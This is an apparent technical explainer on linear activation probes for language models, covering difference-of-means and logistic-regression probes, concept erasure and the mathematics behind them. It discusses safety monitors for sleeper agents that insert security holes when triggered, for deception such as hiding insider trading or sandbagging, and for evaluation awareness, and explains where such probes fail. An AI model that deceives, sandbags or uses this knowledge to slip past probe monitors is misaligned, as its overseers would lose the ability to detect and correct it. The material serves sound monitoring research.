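# When a Linear Probe Learns Only the Difference Between Class Means

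## Linear probes and the difference of class means

A linear probe is a classifier that scores a neural network's internal state by comparing it with one fixed vector. AI safety researchers use such probes on language models to look for properties that the written output may not reveal, such as whether the model is deceiving its user or treating the conversation as a test. Many of these probes need no training in the usual sense. A researcher averages the model's internal state over one set of examples and subtracts the average over a contrasting set. The resulting vector, called the difference of class means, reflects every way the two sets differ on average, including ways the researcher never considered.

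Probing started as a diagnostic technique. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used it to find out what information a linear classifier could recover from each layer of a frozen network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how later researchers turned the diagnostic into a safety monitor. Much of the appeal is that a probe needs little extra computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed, whereas a text-based monitor needs another language model to read the whole output.

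### Activations and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation. In most safety work, the activation comes from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers.

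A single prompt therefore yields many activations, and anyone building a probe has to choose a layer and a position. The last token of the prompt is a common choice of position, because these models process text from left to right and only the last position can draw on all of it. Researchers often try every layer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen et al., 2025) computed a probe at each of 80 layers for each of six datasets and kept the best-scoring probe for each dataset.

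The probe consists of a vector w, as long as the activation, and a number b, the offset. Its score for an activation x is

s(x) = w · x + b,

where the dot product w · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a positive. To obtain w, the researcher needs labelled examples, positive ones that have the property and negative ones that lack it.

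Suppose that activations had only two entries. Two true statements give the activations (5, 1) and (7, 3), and two false statements give (1, 2) and (3, 0). The mean of the true pair is (6, 2) and the mean of the false pair is (2, 1), so the difference of means, written δ, is

δ = (6, 2) − (2, 1) = (4, 1).

With δ as the probe vector and no offset, the true statements score 4·5 + 1·1 = 21 and 4·7 + 1·3 = 31, while the false ones score 6 and 12. A natural threshold is 17.5, the score of the point (4, 1.5) halfway between the two means. A fifth statement with activation (4, 3) scores 19, so the probe classifies it as true.

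This arithmetic does not depend on the labels being about truth. If both true statements had been about cities and both false ones about animals, the same four activations would have produced the same δ, and the probe could equally have been called a city probe.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, calls this method mass-mean probing. Other papers call it DiffMean or DiM. Many papers divide δ by its length, which rescales the scores without changing their order.

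### AUROC and the choice of threshold

Suppose the probe scores six new statements. The three true ones get 22, 19 and 15, and the three false ones get 17, 11 and 8. At the threshold of 17.5, the probe correctly identifies two of the three true statements and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 14 identifies the third but also adds one false alarm.

Papers usually summarize performance over all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The six statements form nine pairs of one true and one false statement, and the true one scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance level, and anything lower means that negatives tend to score above positives. Replacing δ with −δ would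 give 1/9 on the same six statements.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can hide a failure that matters in use. If a change in writing style added 10 to all six scores, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but all six statements would score above 17.5. A monitor needs a threshold that still works on the text it will screen. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving set the threshold so that a lie detector flagged 1% of ordinary assistant replies. Even at that rate, a monitor that screened a million harmless replies would raise about ten thousand false alarms.

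### Logistic regression

The usual alternative to subtracting means is logistic regression. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe the most studied form of activation probe as a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer and one token. The method turns the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b)),

and searches for the w and b that minimise the logistic loss over the n labelled examples,

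L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ],

where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. If the example is in fact positive, it adds 0.13 to the sum; if it is negative, it adds 2.13. Confident mistakes are expensive, so an optimiser that lowers the loss step by step responds mostly to the examples it still gets wrong or nearly wrong. In a difference of means, every example of a class has the same weight. Researchers commonly add a penalty on the length of w, since a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions are nearly always separable without error, and the optimiser could otherwise go on lowering the loss by stretching the vector.

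Either way the result is a linear probe, and its AUROC depends on both the dataset used to compute the vector and the dataset used to test it. Held-out examples from the first dataset share its topics, sentence templates and incidental patterns, so a harder test is transfer to a dataset built differently. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to the activations of LLaMA-2 models on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" or "x is smaller than y", where x and y are numbers, then tested the probes on claims about what Spanish words mean. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, accuracy exceeded 95% for both logistic regression and the difference of means.

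### Safety probes that subtract one mean from another

Several well-known safety probes start from a contrast pair, two inputs meant to differ only in the target concept. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic needed only one pair in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). Sleeper agents are models that researchers have trained to behave well until a cue appears in the prompt. One wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024.

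The researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model twice, once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes". They stored the activation at the final token in a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. With one example per class, each class mean is that example's activation, so this vector is δ. They then took new prompts, recorded the activation at the last token before the model's reply, and projected it onto the vector. The projection separated prompts that would trigger the sabotage from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

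Neither half of the pair mentions code, dates or sabotage, so the transfer is surprising, but the control experiments complicate the result. As expected, the same procedure separated nothing in a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training. In the sleeper agent, however, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this was because, across many middle layers, the activations for coding prompts that would trigger sabotage differed so much from those for prompts that would not that a variety of vectors could pick up the difference. They suspected that the backdoor training might be partly responsible, and left open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would show anything similar.

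Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, applied the one-question method more directly to deception. Their self-description probe uses the question "Are you being deceptive?", and its vector is the activation at "Yes" minus the activation at "No". At test time, they apply the vector to each token of a reply and aggregate the scores. According to von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the vector's sign, which determines which end stands for deception, was chosen based on empirical results.

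Researchers compute refusal directions from larger sets of unpaired prompts, following a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. In a typical version, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) averages the last-token activations of 450 harmful requests, subtracts the average over 450 harmless ones, and divides the difference by its length. Although the result is called a refusal direction, the labels only describe the requests, not whether the model refused them.

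*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) computes a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, each as a difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts. The harmfulness direction uses 100 prompts of each kind, with activations taken at the last token of the user's instruction. The refusal direction uses 128 of each, with activations taken at the last token before the reply begins. Because both calculations use the same kind of label, the case for giving the directions different names rests mainly on where in the prompt the activations come from.

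For evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is undergoing a test, a widely used set of 16 prompt pairs comes from Hua and colleagues (2025). One prompt of a pair announces a real user ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other an evaluator ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:"). Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, replicated the construction. They subtract the last-token activations within each pair and average the 16 differences:

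v = (1/16) Σ [ a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻) ].

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v is again δ. Heidari and colleagues make the real-user prompts the positive class, so a low score suggests an evaluation. In six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the best layer achieved an AUROC above 0.7 in separating ordinary user conversations from honesty-benchmark prompts.

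Anthropic has also used this construction to test a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's February 2026 system card, Anthropic subtracted activations on paired prompts, including Hua's, and then suppressed the resulting vectors inside the model to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Intervening on activations in this way is called steering. In November 2026, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) compared ten linear probes for the same concept in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. Seven were differences of means, four built from contrasting prompts and three from reasoning traces labelled by a second language model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, points out that the method behind all this work has no rule for choosing the prompts. Each research group has to pick a wording, and readers can't tell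 from the reported number which one it picked.

### Deception probes with a fitted vector

The two main deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use logistic regression. For one, they placed the same true scientific statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, then fitted the classifier to the activations at every token of the statement except the last five. The probed text was therefore identical in both classes, and only the instruction before it differed. For the other, they used simple role-play scenarios in which a character has an incentive to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

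Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in situations very different from the training data, including one in which the model conceals insider trading and one in which it deliberately underperforms in a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold allowing 1% false positives on unrelated chat, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies. They called this promising for monitoring but insufficient as a robust defence. They also found that the probe fired far less on chat unrelated to deception, and inferred that it might partly be detecting text related to deception, whether or not the text was deceptive.

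Later detectors are much more complex than a single vector. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on about 153,000 transcripts, and their most elaborate design is a small transformer that takes in six layers and many tokens at once. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which AI agents pursue a hidden side task, their strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that was given only the agents' actions. It is still easiest to work out what a high score consists of when the probe is a single vector.

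What a linear probe learns depends on its training data as well as its fitting method. Von Klinski and colleagues examined eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying and deception, and found that they differed most in the composition of their training data. Several performed worse than chance when the researchers changed which other features correlated with truth. An AUROC of 0.99 shows that projecting onto one vector separates two sets of examples almost perfectly. Researchers who call theviewed direction a probe for deception, truth or test awareness are also claiming that this property produces the separation. How far a high AUROC supports that claim is an open question when the vector is the difference between two class means.

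## Why every useful linear probe depends on the difference of means

In any linear probe, the offset b adds the same amount to every score. The average score of the positive class therefore exceeds the average score of the negative class by exactly

w · μ₁ − w · μ₀ = w · δ,

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two class means. If w is perpendicular to δ, the classes have the same average score. Such a probe might still distinguish them in some other way, for example because the scores of one class are more scattered. Under the losses that researchers normally use to train probes, however, it does no better than a guess that ignores the activation.

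### Equal means leave nothing to gain

The proof comes from research on concept erasure, which tries to remove a property such as gender from a model's activations while leaving everything else intact. Erasure succeeds against a family of predictors if none of them can predict the property better than a constant predictor, which gives every example the same score. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) formally defined this condition as guardedness. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) then proved that activations are guarded against all linear predictors exactly when the class means are equal.

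The constant prediction with the lowest logistic loss is the base rate, the share q of examples that are positive. Belrose and colleagues call the loss of this prediction the trivially attainable loss. It is 0.693 for balanced classes and 0.325 if one example in ten is positive.

Their Theorem 3.1 holds for any loss that is convex in the score, including the logistic loss. A convex curve bends upwards, so the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at the average score. This is Jensen's inequality. Two positive examples that score 3 and −1, for instance, have logistic losses of 0.05 and 1.31, or 0.68 on average. If both scored 1, the loss would be only 0.31. The proof takes four steps:

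1. Split the expected loss by class. It equals q times the average loss on positives plus (1 − q) times the average loss on negatives.
2. Apply Jensen's inequality within each class. The average loss on positives is at least the loss at their average score, w · μ₁ + b. The average loss on negatives is at least the loss at w · μ₀ + b.
3. Use the assumption that the means are equal. Both average scores are then the same number, c.
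4. Compare with a constant. The expected loss is at least that of a predictor that always outputs c, and no constant does better than the trivially attainable loss.

Replacing every activation with its class mean can only help a linear probe, and if the means are equal, the replacement makes the two classes identical. This holds for any number of dimensions and any class shape.

Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse for the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is the logistic loss. If no linear predictor beats the best constant, the class means must be equal. To see why, start from the best constant, with w = 0 and p = q for every example, and ask how the loss responds to a small change in w. Its gradient is

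−E[(y − q) x] = −Cov(x, y) = −q(1 − q) δ.

The covariance Cov(x, y) shows, for each entry of the activation, whether it tends to be higher when the label is 1. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, derives the equality Cov(x, y) = q(1 − q)δ. The covariance is E[xy] − E[x]E[y], which equals q(μ₁ − μ), where μ is the overall mean. Since μ = qμ₁ + (1 − q)μ₀, the difference μ₁ − μ is (1 − q)δ. In the earlier example of two true and two false statements, δ was (4, 1) and q was ½, so the covariance is (1, 0.25). Unless δ is zero, a small step from w = 0 in the direction of δ lowers the loss. A linear probe can therefore do better than a constant exactly when the class means differ, which is also exactly when the activation has nonzero covariance with the label.

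Erasing a concept from linear probes thus only requires an edit that makes the means coincide. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the smallest such edit, measured by the average squared change to the activations. For two classes, and an invertible covariance matrix Σ of all the activations, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − [ δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ] δ.

The bracket is a single number, so each activation moves only along δ. Belrose and colleagues tested the method on representations of short biographies from BERT, an older language model. After the edit, logistic regression could predict a person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

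They also erased part of speech, which has 18 classes, and compared LEACE with INLP, an older method that repeatedly fits a linear classifier and removes the direction it finds. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left enough information for a linear classifier to do better than always guessing the most common class. We would expect this from the theorem, because removing a fitted vector that isn't parallel to δ leaves some of the difference of means behind and also removes other information.

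### The half-space theorems

The class means of real datasets are almost never exactly equal. EleutherAI published two theorems about unequal means in another blog post. The first is that any linear predictor with lower loss than the best constant predictor has a positive dot product with δ. The theorem requires that the loss is convex, and that raising a score never increases the loss on a positive example or reduces it on a negative one.

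The proof extends the earlier one. Suppose that w · δ is zero or negative. Then the average score of the positives is at most the overall average, and that of the negatives is at least the overall average. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each score with its class average cannot increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, because this never lowers a positive's score or raises a negative's. The result is a constant predictor, so the original predictor's expected loss cannot be lower than that of the best constant.

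The other theorem is the converse. If w · δ is positive, some positive factor c and offset b make the score c(w · x) + b beat the best constant. Under the logistic loss, this follows from the gradient above, because the loss initially falls at the rate q(1 − q)(w · δ) as c increases from zero.

EleutherAI states this converse for all convex losses of the kind described, but the proof works only for smooth losses because it sets derivatives to zero. The converse can fail for the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. Suppose one example in ten is positive, all positives have activation +1, and half the negatives have activation +1 and the other half −1. The difference of means is positive, but no function of the activation has a lower hinge loss than the constant −1.

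The condition is easy to meet, as the four statements from the earlier example show. The vector (0, 1) ignores the first entry, which carries most of the difference, but its dot product with δ = (4, 1) is 1, so it meets the condition. With an offset of −1.5, its logistic loss is 0.588, compared with 0.693 for the constant. Multiplying both the vector and the offset by ten raises the loss to 2.5, because one true and one false statement are on the wrong side of the boundary and the probe now assigns high probability to the wrong label for each. The vector (1, −5) has a dot product of −1 with δ, so no offset or positive factor gives it a lower loss than the constant.

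The vectors that satisfy w · δ > 0 fill half the space, namely every direction less than 90 degrees from δ. A vector drawn at random has an even chance of being among them. (EleutherAI also used the half-space to argue that δ is the safest direction for editing activations, which is a separate matter.)

### How far a fitted vector can be from δ

Researchers compare the directions of two vectors by their cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The theorems require only that the cosine between a useful probe and δ be above zero, and measured values cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

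*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports high cosine similarity between the difference of means and the logistic regression direction for two traits. For compassion, the mean cosine across layers was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. The paper attributes the lowest value to greater overlap between the honest and dishonest examples in Qwen.

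*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models rank conflicting instructions, found an average absolute cosine of only 0.069, or an angle of about 86 degrees. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B, typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016. Both probes still separated the classes cleanly.

A four-point dataset that Belrose and colleagues used for another purpose helps explain how this is possible. The first entry of each activation is +1 or −1 at random, independently of the label. The label is also +1 or −1, and the second entry is the sum of the first entry and the label. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so δ = (0, 2).

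| Activation | Label | Score with δ = (0, 2) | Score with (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | 4 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −4 | −1 |

The difference of means, δ, gives one positive and one negative example the same score, so its AUROC is 0.875. The vector (−1, 1) recovers the label perfectly because subtracting the first entry cancels the noise in the second. Its cosine with δ is 0.71. If the second entry contained ten times the first entry plus the label, the perfect vector would be (−10, 1), its cosine with δ would be 0.10, and the AUROC of δ would fall to 0.75.

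The first entry has the same mean in both classes and is useless as a probe on its own, but the perfect probe uses it. A fitted vector can therefore lie mostly along directions where the class means are equal. Correcting for covariance makes this kind of adjustment systematically.

### A large difference of means can be useless

How well a linear probe can separate the classes depends on the size of δ relative to the spread within each class, not on the size of δ alone. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed this with the vectors that language models store for the numbers 0 to 999. They trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and used logistic regression to predict a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer, the standard design for language models. It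 scored at chance for an LSTM, an older design, although the LSTM's ten class means were further apart overall than the transformer's.

The explanation was that the differences between the LSTM's class means lay along directions in which its vectors also varied greatly within each class. Fu and colleagues also proved that class means can differ by any amount while the accuracy of every linear classifier stays arbitrarily close to chance. Their construction places numbers far apart on a line, in blocks of ten whose last digits run from 0 to 9. Numbers ending in 9 have a higher average position than numbers ending in 0, but a linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, and any long interval contains every digit about equally often. With 1,000 numbers, no linear classifier gets more than 10.9% right.

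### Ranking and accuracy do not follow the same rule

The LEACE theorem and the two half-space theorems concern average loss, whereas papers on probes mostly report AUROC or accuracy. These measures can be high even when the means are equal. Suppose that every negative example scores 0, while a positive one scores +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. The average positive score is

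0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−9) = 0,

so the means are equal. Yet a random positive outscores a random negative nine times out of ten, which makes the AUROC 0.9. With balanced classes, a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95% of the examples correctly.

Logistic regression does not exploit this opportunity because the logistic loss penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. These scores, used unchanged, give an average loss of 0.94, well above the 0.693 from a constant prediction, and almost half of that loss comes from the few positives at −9. AUROC also penalizes those positives for ranking below the negatives, but how far below makes no difference. If the outliers moved from −9 to −10, the average positive score would be −0.1 and δ would point the wrong way. Logistic regression and the difference of means would then both rank the examples in reverse, with an AUROC of 0.1, while a vector with a negative dot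 product with δ would still achieve 0.9.

Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, had already proved a general version for accuracy. For any convex loss and any small error rate, they constructed data on which some threshold achieves that rate but the classifier with the lowest loss gets almost everything wrong. Most points lie just on the correct side of zero, and a few lie far on the wrong side. The distant points determine both the sign of δ and the direction of the fitted classifier.

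Fu and colleagues' theorem includes the claim that no linear probe can classify above chance if the class means are equal. A counterexample is a dataset with ten negatives at 0, nine positives at 1 and one positive at −9. Both classes have mean 0, but a threshold between 0 and 1 classifies 19 of the 20 points correctly. This doesn't affect their experiments, because they fitted the probes by logistic regression.

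*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) correctly states that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal, but that a logistic probe fitted to its optimum on such data gives every example the same score. The probe's AUROC on that data is therefore exactly 0.5. LEACE makes the class means equal on the data used for the erasure, so an AUROC of 0.5 on that data is guaranteed and provides no evidence about new data.

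He and colleagues also found that two classes can have equal means over a whole dataset but different means within parts of it. They used LEACE to remove information about whether a chest tube was present from representations of hospital X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe could still detect the tube. Tubes were much more common with one diagnosis than the other, and LEACE had equalized the overall means by making the remaining effect of the tube offset the effect of the diagnosis. Changing the mix of examples can therefore create or remove a difference of means.

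### Nonlinear probes can use the spread

A nonlinear probe can separate classes that have the same mean. If every negative lies at 0 and the positives lie half at −1 and half at +1, squaring the activation separates the classes perfectly. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much information a nonlinear probe can still recover from 13 language models after LEACE. They trained a small neural network on the erased activations to predict three properties. They then also removed the two directions in which the classes' covariance matrices differed most, and trained a new network.

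| Property | Always guessing the majority class | After LEACE | After also removing two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.560 | 0.693 | 0.563 |
| Safety | 0.510 | 0.732 | 0.625 |
| Gender | 0.539 | 0.743 | 0.687 |

The values are average accuracies. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, nearly all the remaining information was in those two directions. In Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 0.920 to 0.551, the same as always guessing the majority class. Some of the drop may have other causes, since removing a direction deletes everything in it, not only the difference in spread. Gender remained readable in most of the models, so the means and two directions of unequal spread did not account for all the gender information.

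Matching the covariances as well as the means is difficult. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes an extension of LEACE that does this by transforming each class differently, and warns that the transformation can add information that identifies the class. EleutherAI observed a similar effect with a simpler edit, which uses the true labels to shift the two classes along δ until their means coincide. Linear probes could no longer detect the concept, but in preliminary experiments neural networks trained on the edited data often predicted it better than networks trained on the original data.

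Combining linear classifiers can also recover information that no single one can use. Ravfogel and colleagues considered four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with the concept present in two opposite quadrants and absent in the other two. The two classes can have equal means, but a four-way linear classifier can still identify the quadrant, which shows whether the concept is present.

### The sense in which δ is all a linear probe has

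We can write any probe vector as w = aδ + v, where a is a number and v is perpendicular to δ. The gap between the classes' average scores is then a times the squared length of δ, whatever v is. Adding v can make the scores within each class less scattered, as in the four-point example, which may greatly improve the AUROC. But v cannot create a gap between the averages, and without one, a linear probe does no better than a constant under a convex loss.

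A probe's usefulness depends on the whole of δ, including any part that doesn't come from truth. Suppose that in the example with δ = (4, 1), truth accounts for (3, 0) of the difference and a mismatch in topic accounts for the remaining (1, 1). The vector (1, −1) has a gap of 3, all from truth, and the vector (0, 1) has a gap of 1, all from topic. Using δ itself as the probe gives a gap of 17, with 12 from truth and 5 from topic. All three vectors have a positive dot product with δ, so each of them, suitably scaled and offset, predicts the label "true" better than a constant does.

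## How logistic regression changes the direction

The difference of means does not depend on how much the activations vary within each class. A fitted probe can give less weight to directions with a lot of within-class variation, and under some assumptions a simple formula gives the size of this reduction.

### Dividing by the covariance

From here on, Σ stands for the within-class covariance matrix, not the covariance of all activations as in the LEACE formula. To compute it, subtract from each activation the mean of its own class and take the covariance of what remains. The gap between the two average scores is again w · δ, and the variance of the scores within a class is wᵀΣw. To separate the classes well, w should make the gap large relative to the spread:

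maximise (w · δ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Setting the gradient to zero shows that Σw must be proportional to δ. Up to scale, the solution is Σ⁻¹δ, the covariance-corrected direction from linear discriminant analysis.

Marks and Tegmark use a hypothetical model to explain why the direction needs to change. The model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't perpendicular to it. The feature varies independently of truth, so its average is the same in both classes, and the difference of means, δ, still points along truth. But projecting onto δ also picks up part of the feature, which adds noise to the scores.

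Suppose that δ = (2, 0), that the feature lies along u = (0.6, 0.8) with a variance of 4, and that everything else adds a variance of 0.25 in every direction. Then

Σ = 0.25·I + 4uuᵀ.

The total variance is 4.25 along u and 0.25 along the perpendicular direction r = (0.8, −0.6). Since δ = 1.2u + 1.6r, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ just divides each part by its variance:

Σ⁻¹δ = (1.2/4.25)u + (1.6/0.25)r ≈ 0.28u + 6.4r ≈ (5.29, −3.61).

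The corrected vector is 34 degrees from δ (cosine 0.83) and almost perpendicular to the unrelated feature. If both classes are Gaussian, the AUROC depends only on the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation of the scores.

| Probe vector | Gap between average scores | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = (2, 0) | 4 | 2.6 | 0.86 |
| Σ⁻¹δ ≈ (5.29, −3.61) | 10.6 | 3.25 | 0.99 |

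The improvement depends on the unrelated feature behaving the same way in new data. If the feature lay along (0.6, −0.8) instead, the corrected vector's AUROC would drop to 0.72, while δ's would stay at 0.86. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the correction only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Experiments are needed to determine which vector transfers better in practice.

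### When logistic regression finds the same vector

Assume that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ. The logarithm of each class's density then contains the term −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which cancels when we compare the classes. This leaves

log [ P(true | x) / P(false | x) ] = δᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant.

The true probability therefore has exactly the form that logistic regression fits, with w = Σ⁻¹δ. The expected logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, so logistic regression with unlimited data would find both the direction and the length of this vector.

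Marks and Tegmark reach the same direction by whitening the activations, which means multiplying each one by Σ^(−1/2). Because the activations then vary equally in all directions within each class, the best logistic vector points along the difference between the class means. In the original coordinates, this vector is Σ⁻¹δ.

The theorem restricts w to length 1, but with this restriction it doesn't hold in general, because whitening changes lengths. In the worked example, Σ⁻¹δ has length 6.4 and is about 34 degrees from δ, while the best vector of length 1 is only about 27 degrees from δ. Limiting the length of w thus keeps a fitted probe closer to the difference of means.

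### Separable data

When a dataset has fewer examples than the activation has entries, the estimated Σ has no inverse, because the sample has no within-class variation in some directions. A linear classifier can then usually separate the training examples without error. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested for separability with six datasets and 28 layers, and a linear classifier made no training errors in 152 of the 168 combinations.

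Without a penalty, the logistic vector then grows without limit, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that under gradient descent its direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. As the vector grows, the loss on a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary, so the nearest examples come to contribute almost all of the gradient. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies this result to linear concept probes trained without a penalty.

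The maximum-margin vector differs from δ for the four statements from the first section. The true statements are at (5, 1) and (7, 3), and the false ones are at (1, 2) and (3, 0). Their within-class covariance matrix is the identity, so the covariance correction changes nothing and Σ⁻¹δ = δ = (4, 1). The maximum-margin vector is (2, 1), the difference between the closest true and false statements, (5, 1) and (3, 0), and depends only on those two. Moving the statement at (7, 3) to (17, 3) would change δ to (9, 1) but would not change the maximum-margin vector.

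Soudry and colleagues point out that training an offset also changes the limit, because gradient descent treats the offset as one more weight. For these four statements, the limit becomes (1, 1) instead of (2, 1). Starting from zero, gradient descent takes its first step along δ, and after enough steps its direction has a cosine of 0.86 with δ.

Training can take a very large number of steps to get close to the limiting direction. In nearly all datasets, the distance to that direction shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly halves the distance, while the loss falls about a thousandfold. A researcher who stops when the loss looks negligible may therefore have a vector whose direction is still far from the limit. Soudry and colleagues note that other optimisers, such as Adam, can converge to different directions.

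### A strong penalty leads back to δ

A penalty on the length of w keeps the vector finite. Suppose researchers minimise the average logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², and leave the offset unpenalised. At the minimum, the gradient with respect to w is zero, so

λw = average of (y − p)x.

As λ grows, w shrinks towards zero, and the predicted probability p approaches the base rate q for every example. The right-hand side then approaches the average of (y − q)x, which the previous section showed to be q(1 − q)δ. For a very strong penalty,

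w ≈ q(1 − q)δ / λ.

The vector is tiny, but it points in the direction of δ. The first gradient step from w = 0 is also proportional to δ if the classes are balanced or the offset starts at the base rate.

If the probe has no offset and the overall mean isn't subtracted from the activations, p approaches ½ instead of q. With three positive examples for every negative one, the limiting direction is then 3μ₁ − μ₀. This vector can consist mostly of what all the activations share, which doesn't help tell the classes apart.

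Xie, Yu and Deng (2019), in *A Matrix-Operation Fast Approximated Solution for Logistic Regression with Strong L2 Regularization*, derived the same limit for centred activations, along with an approximation for weaker penalties. In their notation, X is the matrix of n activations and the penalty is λ‖w‖², added to the summed loss:

w ≈ (2λI + ¼XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ(y − ½).

For balanced classes, this expression is proportional to (Σ + cI)⁻¹δ, with c = 8λ/n. The penalty works as if every direction had an extra variance of c. It cancels the covariance correction wherever c is much larger than the actual variances, and has little effect where c is much smaller. In the worked example, the formula gives these values:

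| Added variance c | Cosine with δ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Limit of large c | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The approximation is most accurate when the penalty keeps all scores small, so the middle rows only approximate what logistic regression would give. The first row is exact for Gaussian classes and unlimited data, and the last row is the limit just derived.

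Because c = 8λ/n, collecting ten times as many examples with λ fixed cuts c to a tenth and moves the fitted vector away from δ. Multiplying all activations by ten multiplies the variances by a hundred, which lowers the cosine with δ from 0.96 to 0.83 at the same penalty. Two probes with the same nominal penalty can therefore differ greatly in how close they are to the difference of means.

### Standardisation changes the limit

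Many researchers standardise the activations first, subtracting the mean of each entry and dividing by its standard deviation. This prevents a few entries with high variance from dominating the penalty, but it also changes what a strong penalty leads to. If entry j has standard deviation sⱼ, the difference of means in standardised coordinates is δⱼ/sⱼ. Converting the weights back to the original coordinates divides by sⱼ again, so the limit is

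wⱼ ∝ δⱼ / sⱼ².

Standardising the activations only partly corrects for covariance, because it adjusts for the variance of each entry but ignores correlations between entries. Suppose δ = (4, 1) and the entries have standard deviations of 4 and 1. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction in the original coordinates approaches that of (0.25, 1), not δ. The cosine between the two is only 0.47.

The cosines in the previous section, 0.99 in one study and 0.069 in another, may therefore depend partly on how the researchers fitted their probes. A cosine between a logistic probe and δ is hard to interpret without knowing the penalty, the number of examples, and the coordinates in which the researchers fitted the probe and compared the two vectors.

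### Choosing the penalty

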